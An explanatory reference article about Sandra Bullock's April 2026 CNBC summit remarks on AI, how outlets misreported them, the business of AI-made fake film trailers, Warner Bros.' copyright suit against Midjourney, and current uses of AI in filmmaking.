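# Sandra Bullock's April 2026 remarks on AI in Hollywood

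## What Bullock said at the CNBC summit

On 16 April 2026 the American actor and producer Sandra Bullock spoke about AI on stage at the Changemakers Summit, a conference that the business news channel CNBC holds in New York. The CNBC journalist Julia Boorstin told her that fans were making trailers for her next film, "Practical Magic 2", with generative AI (software trained on existing material to produce new text, images, sound or video from a prompt), and asked whether she found that weird. Bullock replied that AI is here, that "we have to lean into it", and that some people "will use it for evil". By the next day news outlets in several countries had reported her answer, most of them as advice to Hollywood.

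The fullest record is the transcript that CNBC (2026) published on 17 April and labelled unofficial. It includes the false starts and unfinished sentences that much of the coverage left out. Bullock's whole answer is about 160 words long.

### The setting

The summit honours the women on CNBC's annual Changemakers list. CNBC (2026) announced the third edition on 24 March, describing the women as leaders who affect society, challenge established business practices and drive change across an industry. Few of the speakers it named were connected to film. New York's police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, was to open the day, and the other speakers included the heads of the betting company FanDuel and the accounting software firm Xero.

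Pam Abdy, the film executive among them, runs Warner Bros. Motion Picture Group with Mike De Luca. Bullock was not on the March list; Boorstin brought her out as a surprise guest in the closing session. Bullock agreed that she had come to support Abdy, and later reminded the audience that "this is about her today". Most of the conversation was about how Abdy leads, how both women fit film work around their children, and how the production had coped with a shrinking budget. AI came up once, briefly, late in the talk.

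Bullock has acted since 1987. According to the biography in Apple's *Sandra Bullock*, she won the Academy Award for Best Actress for "The Blind Side" and produced and starred in "Bird Box", "The Unforgivable" and "The Lost City". AARP's *Sandra Bullock, 61, Is Back. She Did It Her Way* (2026) notes that "Practical Magic 2" ended her four-year break from acting. In the 1998 original, she and Nicole Kidman played Sally and Gillian Owens, sisters who are witches. That film did modest business and found its following years later, partly through clips on social media. Bullock and Kidman both produced the sequel, according to Action News Jax's *For Sandra Bullock and Nicole Kidman, 'Practical Magic 2' heals old wounds* (2026), and Warner Bros. planned to release it in September.

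Bullock was speaking both as a performer whose face fans had copied and as a producer with a film to promote, and the studio chief who had backed the film was sitting beside her. This doesn't show that she would have answered differently elsewhere, but with the film five months from release, she had little reason to criticize fans for their enthusiasm.

### The exchange

Boorstin brought up AI after Abdy explained how much Warner Bros. relies on user-generated content in its marketing, meaning material about a film that the audience makes and shares. Boorstin picked up the phrase and said that anyone who searched for a "Practical Magic 2" trailer would find only AI-made ones, with AI versions of Bullock and Kidman. Warner Bros. had shown a teaser to the film trade that week but had not released it to the public. Boorstin asked whether they had seen any of the AI trailers. Abdy had not, though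 she called the fans' interest exciting. Boorstin then asked Bullock whether, as an actor, she found it "weird" that people were using AI to make trailers "with your image".

"Well, there could be worse with my image," Bullock began. Gulf News' *Sandra Bullock on AI in Hollywood, calling for creative use* added "things" in brackets after "worse". She clearly meant that people could do worse things with a picture of her than put it in a trailer. This joke was the closest she came to saying whether she found the trailers weird.

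She said she had not seen them but had seen AI-made material showing her with her children, whose faces she has long kept from the public. She and her children had laughed at it, and she told the audience how sorry she was.

Bullock then said, "But it's here." She had just used "it" to refer to a trailer she had not watched, but from this point to the end of her answer she used it to mean AI in general. She said "A.I." only once, about the pictures of her family.

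Bullock then repeated "we have to" in a series of short sentences, saying that we have to "observe it", "understand it", "lean into it" and use it "in a really constructive and creative way". She put observing and understanding AI before using it, though the order may be accidental because she was speaking off the cuff. She used "we have to" six times in the whole answer, including once to introduce her call for caution.

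Bullock made that call mid-sentence. She said AI should become "our friend rather than" and broke off, presumably before saying "our enemy". She started again with "I mean" and urged people to be "incredibly cautious" because some "will use it for evil and not good". Most of the coverage ends the sentence about friendship at "friend" and presents the warning as a separate thought, but in the transcript she interrupts her most welcoming phrase to give the warning.

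Boorstin said "Right", and Bullock continued, "But I do feel that there's a place for it." She did not say where that place was. She then said, in effect, that she wished hers "were better", a remark that is hard to follow in any version. She was probably joking about the quality of the AI pictures of herself. She repeated "it's here" and finished with a line that outlets report differently. CNBC's transcript has "We have to just be friends in some dark way." Emmons, in *Sandra Bullock says we must 'befriend' AI and 'lean into it'*, quotes her as saying that we have to "just befriend it in some dark way".

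The two wordings sound similar and mean nearly the same thing, though "befriend it" implies slightly more effort than "be friends". Emmons' text and CNBC's also differ on the muddled remark just before, where CNBC has "I see mine" and Emmons has "a scene mine". Only CNBC's version makes sense there, which is some reason to trust its transcript more, but not enough to settle the last line. Both include "just" and "in some dark way", so with either verb Bullock was describing a friendship with something wrong with it, and she sounded more resigned than eager.

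Abdy offered a gentler summary, "Acknowledge it and understand it", and Bullock said yes. Boorstin then asked Abdy about Warner Bros.' AI strategy, and Abdy replied that the studio should treat AI as a tool for storytellers. Nobody asked Bullock about studio policy. The talk then moved to Paramount's planned purchase of Warner Bros.

### "We" and "lean into"

Bullock never explained whom she meant by "we". She may have meant actors, since Boorstin had addressed her as one, but she was also there as a producer, and her audience was mostly women in business with no connection to film. Or she may have meant everybody, as people do when they talk about living with a new technology. Abdy narrowed the meaning a moment later, when she credited Bullock with the idea and applied it to "we as a community", apparently the film business.

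Reporters narrowed her remarks further, to Hollywood and creative workers. IANS's *Sandra Bullock on AI*, which follows a report by the trade outlet Deadline, has her speaking of "her fellow movie and TV professionals". A second story from the same Indian news agency, *Sandra Bullock says Hollywood should be more open to AI*, names Hollywood in its headline. The Express Tribune's *After Reese Withserspoon, Sandra Bullock makes bold AI call* (2026) describes the people she was urging on as "creatives", and Deccan Chronicle's *There Is a Place for AI in Hollywood* adds "in Hollywood" to her words "there's a place for it".

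Bullock did not use the word "Hollywood" in her answer, or mention unions, contracts, jobs or studios. Reporters guessed that she was talking about Hollywood. The guess was fair, because the interview was about a Hollywood film and the film unions were negotiating new AI terms at the time, so readers had reason to take any star's view as a contribution to that dispute.

The headlines focus mainly on the phrase "lean into". Bullock used it twice more in the same interview, which gives some evidence of what she means by it. The first time, she was explaining why she had turned down the sequel before agreeing to it. She said she believes that timing "is there for a reason" and that it helps to "lean into it a little bit". There the phrase means something like trusting a process one doesn't control. In her case that involved a long wait, since the project had not felt right to her for years.

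The second time, she was talking about Instagram. *Sandra Bullock joins Instagram a year after scammers impersonated her* (Gomez, 2026) reported that she had opened her account on 14 April, two days before the summit, and had 4.3 million followers in under 24 hours. Bullock said she had been reluctant, and that she never jumps on anything and always needs a plan. She had asked herself, among other things, how badly she could get it wrong. She said the mistakes would come, and "I'm just going to lean into that".

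In both cases, she leans into something that arrives whether she likes it or not. This fits her remark "it's here", which she made just before telling people to lean into AI and repeated at the end. On this reading, "lean into" is closer to accepting that AI won't go away than to taking it up with enthusiasm.

Bullock went no further than acceptance on timing and Instagram, but on AI her next words were that we have to "use it". That is a recommendation, though a general one, so outlets had grounds to report that she favoured using AI. Geo News (2026) described her as "urging Hollywood to embrace" the technology, which is stronger than her words but consistent with them. Good Morning America, recalling the remark in a later story about the actress Demi Moore, wrote that Bullock had "advocated for AI understanding", which is milder and closer to the first half of her list than to the second.

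Bullock recommended almost nothing that anyone could act on. She gave no example of a constructive use of AI, in film or outside it, and proposed no safeguard, such as a law, a contract clause or a label on AI-made video. She also did not identify who would use AI "for evil", although scammers had been impersonating her online for more than a year.

### The terms

Bullock's "it" covered several things that the law, the unions and the industry treat differently. A person's likeness is their recognisable face, body or voice. Boorstin used the everyday equivalent, "image", but that word leaves out the voice, which AI can also copy.

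A deepfake is an image, sound or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Bullock has been the subject of many. *FAKE AI Sandra Bullock Videos Try To Seduce You With Congeniality* (Tereszcuk, 2026) describes TikTok clips in which a figure with her face insists she is real and asks viewers for their phone numbers.

A digital replica is an AI or computer copy of a particular performer that can appear in new scenes. The term applies whether or not the performer consented to the copy. Good Morning America noted that filmmakers used AI to recreate the late actor Val Kilmer for "As Deep as the Grave". A synthetic performer is an AI-made character that is not a copy of any one identifiable actor. The best known is Tilly Norwood, whom the press usually calls an AI "actress", in quotation marks.

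People use the first two of these terms loosely. On 30 November 2026, more than 6,000 people, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, signed an open letter to the British government from the actors' union Equity. *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) describes the letter as targeting deepfakes, while Global News' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes* (2026) describes it as being about "unauthorised and malicious" digital replicas. Both descriptions are right, because a replica that puts an actor in a scene she never played is also a deepfake, though only the word "deepfake" suggests deceit.

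The fan-made trailers that Boorstin described use Bullock's likeness in scenes she did not shoot. That makes them deepfakes in the broad sense, even if the fans meant no harm and fooled nobody. The AI versions of Bullock in them are digital replicas rather than synthetic performers, because viewers are meant to recognise her. An actor could welcome AI as an editing tool and still object to a replica of her own face. Bullock's answer does not separate the two uses, so it does not show how she would feel about each.

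### Errors in the coverage

Some outlets changed the exchange as well as interpreting it, and the most important change concerns consent. TheWrap's *Sandra Bullock Hasn’t Seen Those AI Trailers for ‘Practical Magic 2’* has Boorstin asking whether it is weird to see people use Bullock's image and likeness "without her consent", but Boorstin's question in the transcript does not mention consent. The added words make Bullock's answer, "there could be worse", seem unconcerned about people using an actor's face without asking, when she was joking about some odd videos. She did not give a view on consent that day.

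TheWrap also joined two distant parts of the answer without marking the gap. In its version, Bullock says that there could be worse with her image, then "Sorry", then "But it's here", so she seems to be apologizing for the joke. In the transcript, "Sorry" comes at the end of the omitted passage about her children, where she is expressing regret over the pictures of them. This is the only time in the answer that she is sorry about something AI had done. Geo News and IANS printed the same shortened quotation. IANS took its text from Deadline, so the cut may have spread from a single early report.

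Some coverage also confused the location. Bullock and Kidman had presented "Practical Magic 2" on 14 April at CinemaCon, a film industry convention in Las Vegas. The CNBC interview took place two days later, on the other side of the country. No Film School's *Sandra Bullock Wants You to Make AI Your "Friend"* (2026) merges the two. It cites a Deadline report from CinemaCon, has Bullock speaking at both events, and says that someone "confronted" her with the trailers during a press segment for the film. Nobody at the summit showed her a trailer, and she said she had not seen one. The mistake makes her advice to lean into AI look like a message to her own industry, when her audience had come to celebrate women in business.

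Headline writers critical of AI interpreted the remark in its strongest form. The A.V. Club's *Ignoring her time in The Net, Sandra Bullock thinks we need to* jokes that the star of a 1995 thriller about computer crime now wants peace with "AI overlords". The List's *Sandra Bullock Tainted Her Reputation With This Hot Take* presents her answer as a scandal.

### The film's publicity in August and September

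Bullock gave more interviews as the release approached, but none is known to include further remarks about AI. On the podcast "SmartLess" in August, she discussed scammers and joining Instagram, according to SiriusXM's *Sandra Bullock Returns to ‘SmartLess’* (2026). *Sandra Bullock reveals how scams worth 'thousands of dollars' convinced her* (Sanwari, 2026) presented the scams as her reason for opening the account. In April, she had instead cited the chance to support the film.

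## The AI trailers that prompted the question

The trailers that Boorstin described belong to a genre older than generative AI. For years amateur editors have made "concept trailers" for films that have not come out, or never will, by cutting together scenes from the actors' earlier work. *Inside the strange, enthusiastic world of YouTube's fake trailer community* (MacNeill, 2023) describes a small group who had been doing this for a decade and whose trailers both delighted and fooled fans. An editor known as VJ4rawr2 had a hit with "Titanic 2: Jack's Back", a trailer for a made-up sequel to *Titanic*.

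An AI fan trailer is an unofficial trailer for a real or imagined film, made wholly or partly with generative AI. Editors can put Bullock in a new story by reusing old footage of her, but AI also lets them show her acting and speaking in scenes she never performed.

### How an AI fan trailer is made

The maker starts by collecting images of the actors, such as film stills, publicity photographs and interview clips. The 1998 film provides plenty for "Practical Magic 2", but showing the sisters at their present age also requires recent photographs.

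The maker then gives an image generator a picture and a written prompt, such as one that places the woman pictured in a candlelit kitchen. The generator returns a new still with a similar face, and the maker tries again if the face is slightly off. Net Influencer lists two such generators, Midjourney and Leonardo, among the tools of Screen Culture, a YouTube channel that built a business on fake trailers.

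Next, a video model animates the still by generating frames that might plausibly follow it. The resulting clips usually last a few seconds, which would be a serious limit in a full scene but matters less in trailers because their shots are short. EBU Spotlight's *Trailer for Bond film starring Henry Cavill with millions of views* examined one such video. It runs for 92 seconds and opens with the Universal and Metro Goldwyn Mayer logos, followed by brief clips that seem to show Cavill and Margot Robbie in the next James Bond film. The channel KH Studio posted it on 13 April 2024, and it had more than 2.2 million views four days later.

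For the sound, the maker can reuse a line from an old film or clone the actor's voice. Cloning software uses recordings of a person to read new text in a similar voice. Screen Culture used ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices.

The maker then edits the generated shots together with music, titles and, often, real footage. Screen Culture did this in a supposed "release trailer" for Warner Bros.' "A Minecraft Movie", according to Film Stories' *YouTube demonetises fake, AI-generated film trailers*. Mixing in real footage makes a fake harder to spot, because a viewer who recognises one genuine shot has some reason to trust the next.

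The last step is to attract viewers. People look for new trailers by searching YouTube for the film's name and the word "trailer", so makers put those words in the title. They also put a star's face in the thumbnail and can add false details in the description. KH Studio, for example, wrote under its Bond video that filming was due in 2024. Screen Culture's trailers often ranked above the studios' own in YouTube's search results, according to PetaPixel's *How Movie Studios Cash In on Fake AI Movie ‘Trailers’ on YouTube* (2025).

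Newer models combine several of these steps. Midjourney began as an image generator, but by the summer of 2025 it could also animate its own pictures, so one subscription now covers both. Video models such as Google's Veo 3, also from 2025, generate speech and sound effects along with the picture. One person can now do much of the work that Screen Culture's team of editors did.

Poor picture quality can also help a fake succeed. In *The Rise And Fall Of AI-Generated Trailers*, Johnston describes a clip that spread widely on X in December 2024 and looked like a "Jurassic World: Rebirth" trailer secretly filmed in a cinema. The poor quality was consistent with secret filming and helped hide the clip's flaws. Viewers became suspicious when Scarlett Johansson's character grew scales and wondered aloud whether she was turning into a dinosaur.

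### The "Practical Magic 2" trailers

Boorstin did not name a channel or describe a video when she brought up the "Practical Magic 2" trailers. No detailed account of any trailer is known, so it is unclear who made them, when they appeared or how many people watched them.

Her remark that a search returned only AI-made trailers is still believable, because the real teaser was not yet online. Abdy also partly confirmed the story, saying she had heard about the AI trailers the day before, when a colleague from the corporate side of Warner Bros. looked for the trailer. She broke off before saying what the colleague found, but it was presumably the fakes.

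The timing helped the makers of the fake trailers. Fans could read in reports from CinemaCon that a teaser existed, but the studio had not released it to them. The "Jurassic World" clip exploited the same sort of gap. Warner Bros. put its trailer online on 20 April, four days after the summit. ARY News' *Practical Magic 2 trailer sparks nostalgia with return of iconic witch sisters* noted that the trailer introduced Joey King as Sally's daughter and brought back Stockard Channing and Dianne Wiest as the aunts, which gave viewers something to check the fakes against. Gooden (2026), in *PRACTICAL MAGIC 2 Trailer Is Full of Moonlight Mischief and Love*, reported that the studio released another trailer on 24 June, ahead of the film's opening on 11 September.

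Some of the AI trailers may have been "fan-generated", as Boorstin called them. But by 2026 some channels were also making fake trailers for advertising money, and these channels will make one for any film that people are searching for.

### The money in fake trailers

In March 2025 Deadline published an investigation into the two largest makers of such trailers, Screen Culture, based in India, and KH Studio, based in the country of Georgia. Screen Culture's founder, Nikhil P. Chaudhari, had turned a hobby into a company. The channel had 1.4 million subscribers and 1.4 billion views. Net Influencer reported that the channel's audience had doubled in the two years after it adopted AI tools. Other things may have helped it grow, but AI let it produce more. KH Studio had about 724,000 subscribers and specialised in imaginary casting, such as Leonardo DiCaprio in "Squid Game".

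Deadline also found that Hollywood studios had been taking the advertising revenue from some of these videos. A studio whose material appears in a YouTube video can have the video removed, or leave it up and claim the money. According to emails Deadline saw, Warner Bros. Discovery claimed the revenue from Screen Culture's fake trailers for "Superman" and "House of the Dragon". Sony Pictures did the same with fakes for "Spider-Man" and "Kraven the Hunter". Tubefilter's *Hollywood studios were claiming AdSense revenue from YouTube’s deluge of AI slop* (2025) names Paramount as well.

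Nobody has published how much the studios have earned from the fake trailers. Removing a fake ends both its income and any publicity it brings, so a studio has a commercial reason to claim the revenue and leave the video online, even if it is misleading. Engadget's *Movie studios have been making serious money from AI slop on YouTube* guessed that James Gunn, who directed "Superman", did not know that Warner Bros. Discovery was earning from the imitations. SAG-AFTRA, the main US union of screen actors, called the practice a "race to the bottom". Its members had a particular grievance because a studio's claim rests on its ownership of footage and characters, not on the actor's face.

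YouTube responded by removing both channels from its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators, and this also ended the studios' income from them. According to TechRadar's *Hollywood studios can't make money from AI-powered fake movie trailers on YouTube*, the rules at issue require creators who borrow material to add something original, and forbid them from misleading viewers or making videos only to collect views.

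KH Studio's founder objected to the word "misleading". In a statement quoted by Backstage Country (2025), the founder described more than three years of full-time work and said the aim was "to explore creative possibilities", not to misrepresent real releases. This defence has some merit, because anyone who knows "Squid Game" would see that a trailer putting DiCaprio in it is a fantasy. It is much weaker for the Bond video, which carried two studio logos and appeared while the press was speculating about who would replace Daniel Craig.

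In May 2025, YouTube also cut off advertising on the same creators' smaller channels, Screen Trailers and Royal Trailer. PetaPixel's *YouTube Takes Action Against Fake AI-Generated Movie Trailers* (2025) quotes YouTube as saying its penalties apply to every channel an offending creator owns.

The creators then started labelling their videos with phrases such as "parody" and "concept trailer", but according to Wide Open Country, they later dropped the labels. In December YouTube shut down both main channels, as Android Authority's *Sick of fake AI movie trailers on YouTube?* (2025) reported on the 19th. Together the channels had more than two million subscribers and more than a billion views.

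heise online's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers* gives YouTube's reasons as breaches of its policies on spam and misleading metadata, meaning the titles, descriptions and tags that tell viewers what a video is. Those policies do not forbid AI, or the use of an actor's face. A channel could in principle have posted the same shots under an honest title and stayed within them. Nor did the shutdown end the genre, to judge by what Boorstin's search returned four months later.

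### Abdy's comparison

Abdy cited people recreating the scene in "Sinners" where vampires come to the door, and people dressing up to see "Barbie", as examples of user-generated content. She and De Luca call this "participatory theater". "Practical Magic" had similar participation, with midnight margarita parties and bridal showers where the guests dress as the Owens sisters.

Boorstin then cited the AI trailers as another example. Abdy agreed. She called the trailers "not great", without saying why, but also "exciting", because they showed that people wanted to "come and play with the movie".

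Fans in costume fit her argument well. A woman who dresses as Gillian Owens for a party uses a Warner Bros. character and perhaps copies Nicole Kidman's hairstyle, but nobody mistakes her for Kidman, and she may well buy a ticket to the film.

A trailer cut from old clips fits less well because it can deceive, and MacNeill's editors were fooling people before AI tools were common. But every shot in such a trailer comes from a performance the actor agreed to give, even if it was for a different film. The editor copies a good deal of the studio's property but needs no new performance from the actor. An AI trailer may contain no footage from any film, and so copy less from the studio, but it can make the actor appear to give a performance she never gave.

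A clear label, such as "AI concept trailer" at the start of the title, removes most of the deception, but it has to be where people will see it. KH Studio described its videos as concept trailers in the "About" section of its channel, which few people read before pressing play. Labels can also get lost when someone copies a clip to another site. Even a French television station picked up one of Screen Culture's "Superman" trailers in 2024, apparently believing it was real, according to Film Stories' *YouTube has deleted two major channels which specialised in fake film trailers*.

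If the title says that the trailer is AI-made, viewers know that Bullock did not film the scene, but she still appears in it without having agreed. Her interests here differ from those of Warner Bros., which has a film to sell and can reasonably welcome a well-labelled trailer as free publicity. That difference may be why Boorstin, after hearing that Abdy was excited, put the question again to Bullock "as an actor". Whether the law or YouTube's likeness-detection tools would help an actor who objected is a separate question.

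An unlabelled AI trailer that passes as official has all of these problems and can also get in the way of the real campaign. Screen Culture's videos competed with official trailers for the same searches, and a fake for the series "Alien: Earth" appeared directly beneath the genuine one. Chaudhari argues that his videos promote the films. They may for some viewers, but they can also mislead people about the story and cast, which the studio then has to correct. The damage to "Practical Magic 2" was probably small, since the official trailer arrived within days.

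Abdy's inference about demand holds even for these fakes, because people don't search for the trailer of a film that doesn't interest them. But most of the views come from people who wanted to see the official trailer and got something else, not from people who wanted to play with the movie. Their clicks on a convincing thumbnail show only curiosity, not the affection people showed for "Barbie" by making the effort to dress up.

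Profit is a poor test of which trailers are acceptable. A hobbyist who earns nothing can mislead as many people as a company can, and Screen Culture and KH Studio kept posting after YouTube stopped running ads on their videos. Money explains why there are so many fakes, but people object to them because they deceive viewers or use an actor's face without permission. Fans in costume do neither, so "Barbie" and "Sinners" are good evidence that Warner Bros. gains from an active audience, but they give it little reason to welcome AI trailers.

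### The suit against Midjourney

Warner Bros. has been much less tolerant of Midjourney, which sells AI tools. It sued the company in a federal court in Los Angeles in September 2025, three months after Disney and Universal filed a similar case. Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025) reported that the studio accused Midjourney of stealing its works to generate pictures of Batman, Superman, Bugs Bunny, Scooby-Doo and others.

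IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025) explains the two main claims in the 87-page complaint. The first is that Midjourney directly infringes copyright by copying Warner Bros.' works to train its models and by producing images of the studio's characters. In the studio's examples, vague prompts that named no characters, such as "classic comic book superhero battle," produced images of its heroes. The second claim is a fallback in case the court decides that the subscribers who type the prompts are the infringers. Warner Bros. argues that Midjourney would still be responsible, because it could block such prompts and chooses not to.

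Warner Bros. cited Midjourney's conduct as proof of that choice. When Midjourney introduced video, its software blocked users from animating many images of the studio's characters. Midjourney then lifted the restriction and told users to expect "fewer blocked jobs". Warner Bros. wants damages of up to $150,000 for each work and an order to stop the infringement.

Screen Culture used Midjourney, so Warner Bros. Discovery may have earned advertising money from Superman images made with the tool it later sued over, although it is not known which software produced the shots in that trailer.

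The two positions are legally consistent, because a copyright owner can tolerate one use of its work and sue over another. The targets also differ, since one is a channel that draws attention to a forthcoming film and the other is a company that, by Warner Bros.' estimate, took in $300 million from subscriptions in 2024. But one allegation is awkward for the studio. AM 920 The Answer's *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney for AI-generated images of Superman, Bugs Bunny* quotes the complaint's allegation that Midjourney causes "consumer confusion" by letting subscribers believe that Warner Bros. has authorised the images. People who watched a fake "Superman" trailer that the studio had left online, and was earning money from, had at least as much reason to believe the studio had authorised it.

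The suit would also do little for Bullock directly. Warner Bros. is defending its copyright in characters, and copyright does not cover an actor's face. If the studio wins, Midjourney may have to stop generating images of Superman, but the ruling would not by itself prevent anyone from generating images of Bullock.

Midjourney denies infringement. Its main defence is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying, depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Midjourney also argued that the studios never used its takedown procedure, and that studios which benefit from AI tools "cannot have it both ways". The second argument concerns the studios' own use of AI, not the money from fake trailers.

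On 15 June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to hand over some data about their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests (Atkins, 2026, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Two weeks later, Midjourney asked the court to review the decision. It argues that if the studios also train AI on other people's copyrighted work, that would be strong evidence that the film industry regards the practice as fair (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, has called Midjourney's requests a "fishing expedition".

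In July Midjourney also asked the court to throw out part of the case. It argued that an online service is not liable merely because some of its users infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It relied on a March Supreme Court decision involving the internet provider Cox that narrowed such companies' liability for what their customers do. The studios replied in August that under this decision they can still sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. The motion challenges only the claim that Midjourney contributed to its users' infringement, so even if it succeeds, the studios can still argue that Midjourney itself did the copying.

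The court has combined the Warner Bros. case with the one from Disney and Universal and has not yet decided whether Midjourney's training was fair use. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the latest step, a 29 September order that both sides had agreed on. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. As of mid-October, Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion over users' infringement.

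## What constructive use of AI in film means

Bullock asked people to use AI constructively but gave no examples. Abdy came closer to setting a standard a moment later, when Boorstin asked about Warner Bros.' strategy. According to CNBC's transcript, Abdy wondered how AI would "help us make movies better for the filmmakers" and concluded that "it has to be a tool for the storytellers".

### Abdy's test

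Taken literally, Abdy's standard requires AI to improve the film and to serve the people telling the story. She didn't mention cost, so a tool that only made a film cheaper wouldn't meet the standard, although a studio could reply that it spends the savings on something else the audience will see.

She didn't define "storytellers" either. Earlier in the interview, she said that she and De Luca "bet on filmmakers" and let them drive the storytelling, so she probably meant directors, writers and producers more than electricians or painters. If so, the test rules out software that makes creative choices in place of filmmakers or that studios impose on them against their wishes.

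Defining constructive use as a storyteller using a tool would still let a director generate a street instead of paying carpenters to build one, or put a dead actor's face in a scene without asking the family. Abdy addressed who decides, but not whose work the tool replaces or who consented.

IATSE, the main union of American film crews, had already added one of those conditions. According to Duke University, the union welcomed AI in its 2023 principles as a tool for its members, provided that they didn't lose jobs to it. A generated street could therefore satisfy Abdy but still break IATSE's condition if union members lost jobs because of it.

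Warner Bros.' own films offer few cases for the test. In July, eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) listed the company among five traditional studios that had officially held back from using AI. The clearest cases come from Netflix and independent productions.

### What the tools do

AI can help before filming begins. A director supplies script pages, sketches or photographs, and a generator returns stills or a rough moving storyboard. In *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*, Loving (2026) reported that the writer and director Eliza McNitt said such tools let her communicate "so much more clearly with my crew". The crew still designs, builds and lights the scene, and none of the generated pictures has to reach the screen. However, seeing a finished-looking room before she has started on one can narrow a designer's choices.

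Much of the routine work comes after filming. Effects artists often have to separate an actor from the background, a job known as rotoscoping, which once meant tracing the outline by hand, frame after frame. Software now produces a matte, a moving mask that marks the actor in each frame, and artists correct its errors, often around hair. Similar tools reduce noise, sharpen old footage and erase safety wires. Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood* gives the example of smoothing over the makeup line of a bald cap in "One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest".

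Few people would call uses of AI such as removing a wire from a shot a threat to storytelling, since the wire was never meant to be seen. Such uses are also common, as *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) points out, and *Why ‘boring’ AI is Hollywood’s best bet* (Fear, 2026) supports them.

To make a background, the crew films the actors on a mostly bare stage and gives AI software pictures of the setting. The software generates the surroundings and fits them to the shot. Jon Erwin's company and the AI video firm Luma developed a version of this method for the historical drama "Young Washington". According to eNCA, their version can add the backdrop within minutes of a take, so the director can see the result and reshoot while the actors are still there. Erwin says that actors drive all the performances and that the tools enlarge the sets around them.

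For crowd scenes, the crew films a small group of extras, and software fills the rest of the square or stadium with generated figures. Artists then look for repeated faces and people walking through each other. The actors in front may notice no difference, but the production needs fewer extras.

De-ageing starts with new footage of an actor and pictures taken when the actor was younger. A model trained on those pictures generates a younger face and matches it to the actor's expression in each frame. Robert Zemeckis used the technique on Tom Hanks and Robin Wright in "Here" (2024). The actor still has to give the performance, and has to move like a younger person because the model changes only the face.

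AI dubbing software redraws a speaker's mouth in the original picture to match a new voice track in another language. A translator still has to write lines that work, and somebody has to check the result. The voice can be a clone or a real recording. For the 2025 American release of the Swedish film "Watch the Skies", the original cast recorded their own lines in English. They kept control of their performances, but this left no work for the English-speaking actors who would normally have dubbed them.

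Software can also generate a whole scene without a camera. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists image and video diffusion among the main techniques. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture that fits the prompt. The maker prompts, selects and edits, as for an AI fan trailer, but the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as the number of boats in a harbour at dawn.

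Some feature-length films now rely on this method. Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You*, reported in August that Higgsfield was giving away the prompts behind its film. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, noted that the Tribeca festival had accepted its first AI-generated feature.

### Who decides

Steven Soderbergh's documentary "John Lennon: The Last Interview" is a fairly clear case of a director choosing to use AI himself. It uses an interview that Lennon and Yoko Ono gave to a San Francisco radio crew on 8 December 1980, hours before Lennon's murder. The nearly three-hour recording has no pictures, so Soderbergh filled most of the 97-minute film with photographs and archive footage. He used images made with Meta's AI for about a tenth of the film, according to The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta’s AI in his Lennon documentary*.

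Soderbergh told Deadline that he hadn't used AI "to fool somebody or manipulate them", and compared it to ordinary visual effects, as Lakes Media Network's *Director Steven Soderbergh talks using AI in new John Lennon documentary* reported. Cary Woods, who produced "Kids" and "Gummo", defends the film on similar grounds in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (Woods, 2026), describing AI as serving a specific purpose within a project that a human directs.

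Even so, many critics at Cannes disliked the AI passages. The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* answers the question in its title with "It's easy if you try". TheWrap's review of the documentary (2026) was more positive about the film overall and said the interview would have made it notable however Soderbergh had illustrated it.

Soderbergh considers the version with AI better than the one without, according to *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ* on the Russian film site Фильм Про. Abdy asked for films that are better "for the filmmakers", so Soderbergh's opinion would presumably count for more than the critics'. That is a weakness in her test, because a director can fully control a tool and still use it badly.

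Soderbergh also argues that people would have reacted differently if he had made the same 9 minutes and 40 seconds with conventional effects, for $2.5 million over two years. He may be right about critics who object to AI on principle. But the comparison is hypothetical, and he is defending his own film. The comparison also gives visual effects artists a reason to object however the images look, because they would have done those two years of work.

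Maggie Gyllenhaal, an actor and director, has described the opposite experience. Others pressed her to use AI tools, which she said "fundamentally did not work". By her account, the tools failed both parts of Abdy's test, since she hadn't chosen them and they didn't help her film. Her complaint is useful evidence because most of the people who praise these tools, including Affleck and Erwin, also own or sell them. But one director's trouble doesn't show that the tools are generally poor, and they may work very well for other tasks.

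TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* reports that the AI video company Runway also had trouble at the studio Lionsgate. Lionsgate still bought a stake in Runway in June.

Pressure to use AI can also come from the budget. Matt Damon, who made "The Odyssey" with Christopher Nolan on three continents, told reporters that he doubts people will get the resources to film that way for much longer. If financiers come to believe that generating a coastline costs a fraction of what filming one does, they may pay only for the generated one. The director would still choose how the coastline looked, but would lose the more important choice of whether to film a real one.

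The filmmakers chose to rebuild the Owens sisters' house at full size for "Practical Magic 2." Bullock brought this up at the summit while discussing how she and Kidman work together. She credited "an entire crew of craftsmen" for the house on the cliff, with its orchard and apple trees, and added that they were still working after the two stars had gone home.

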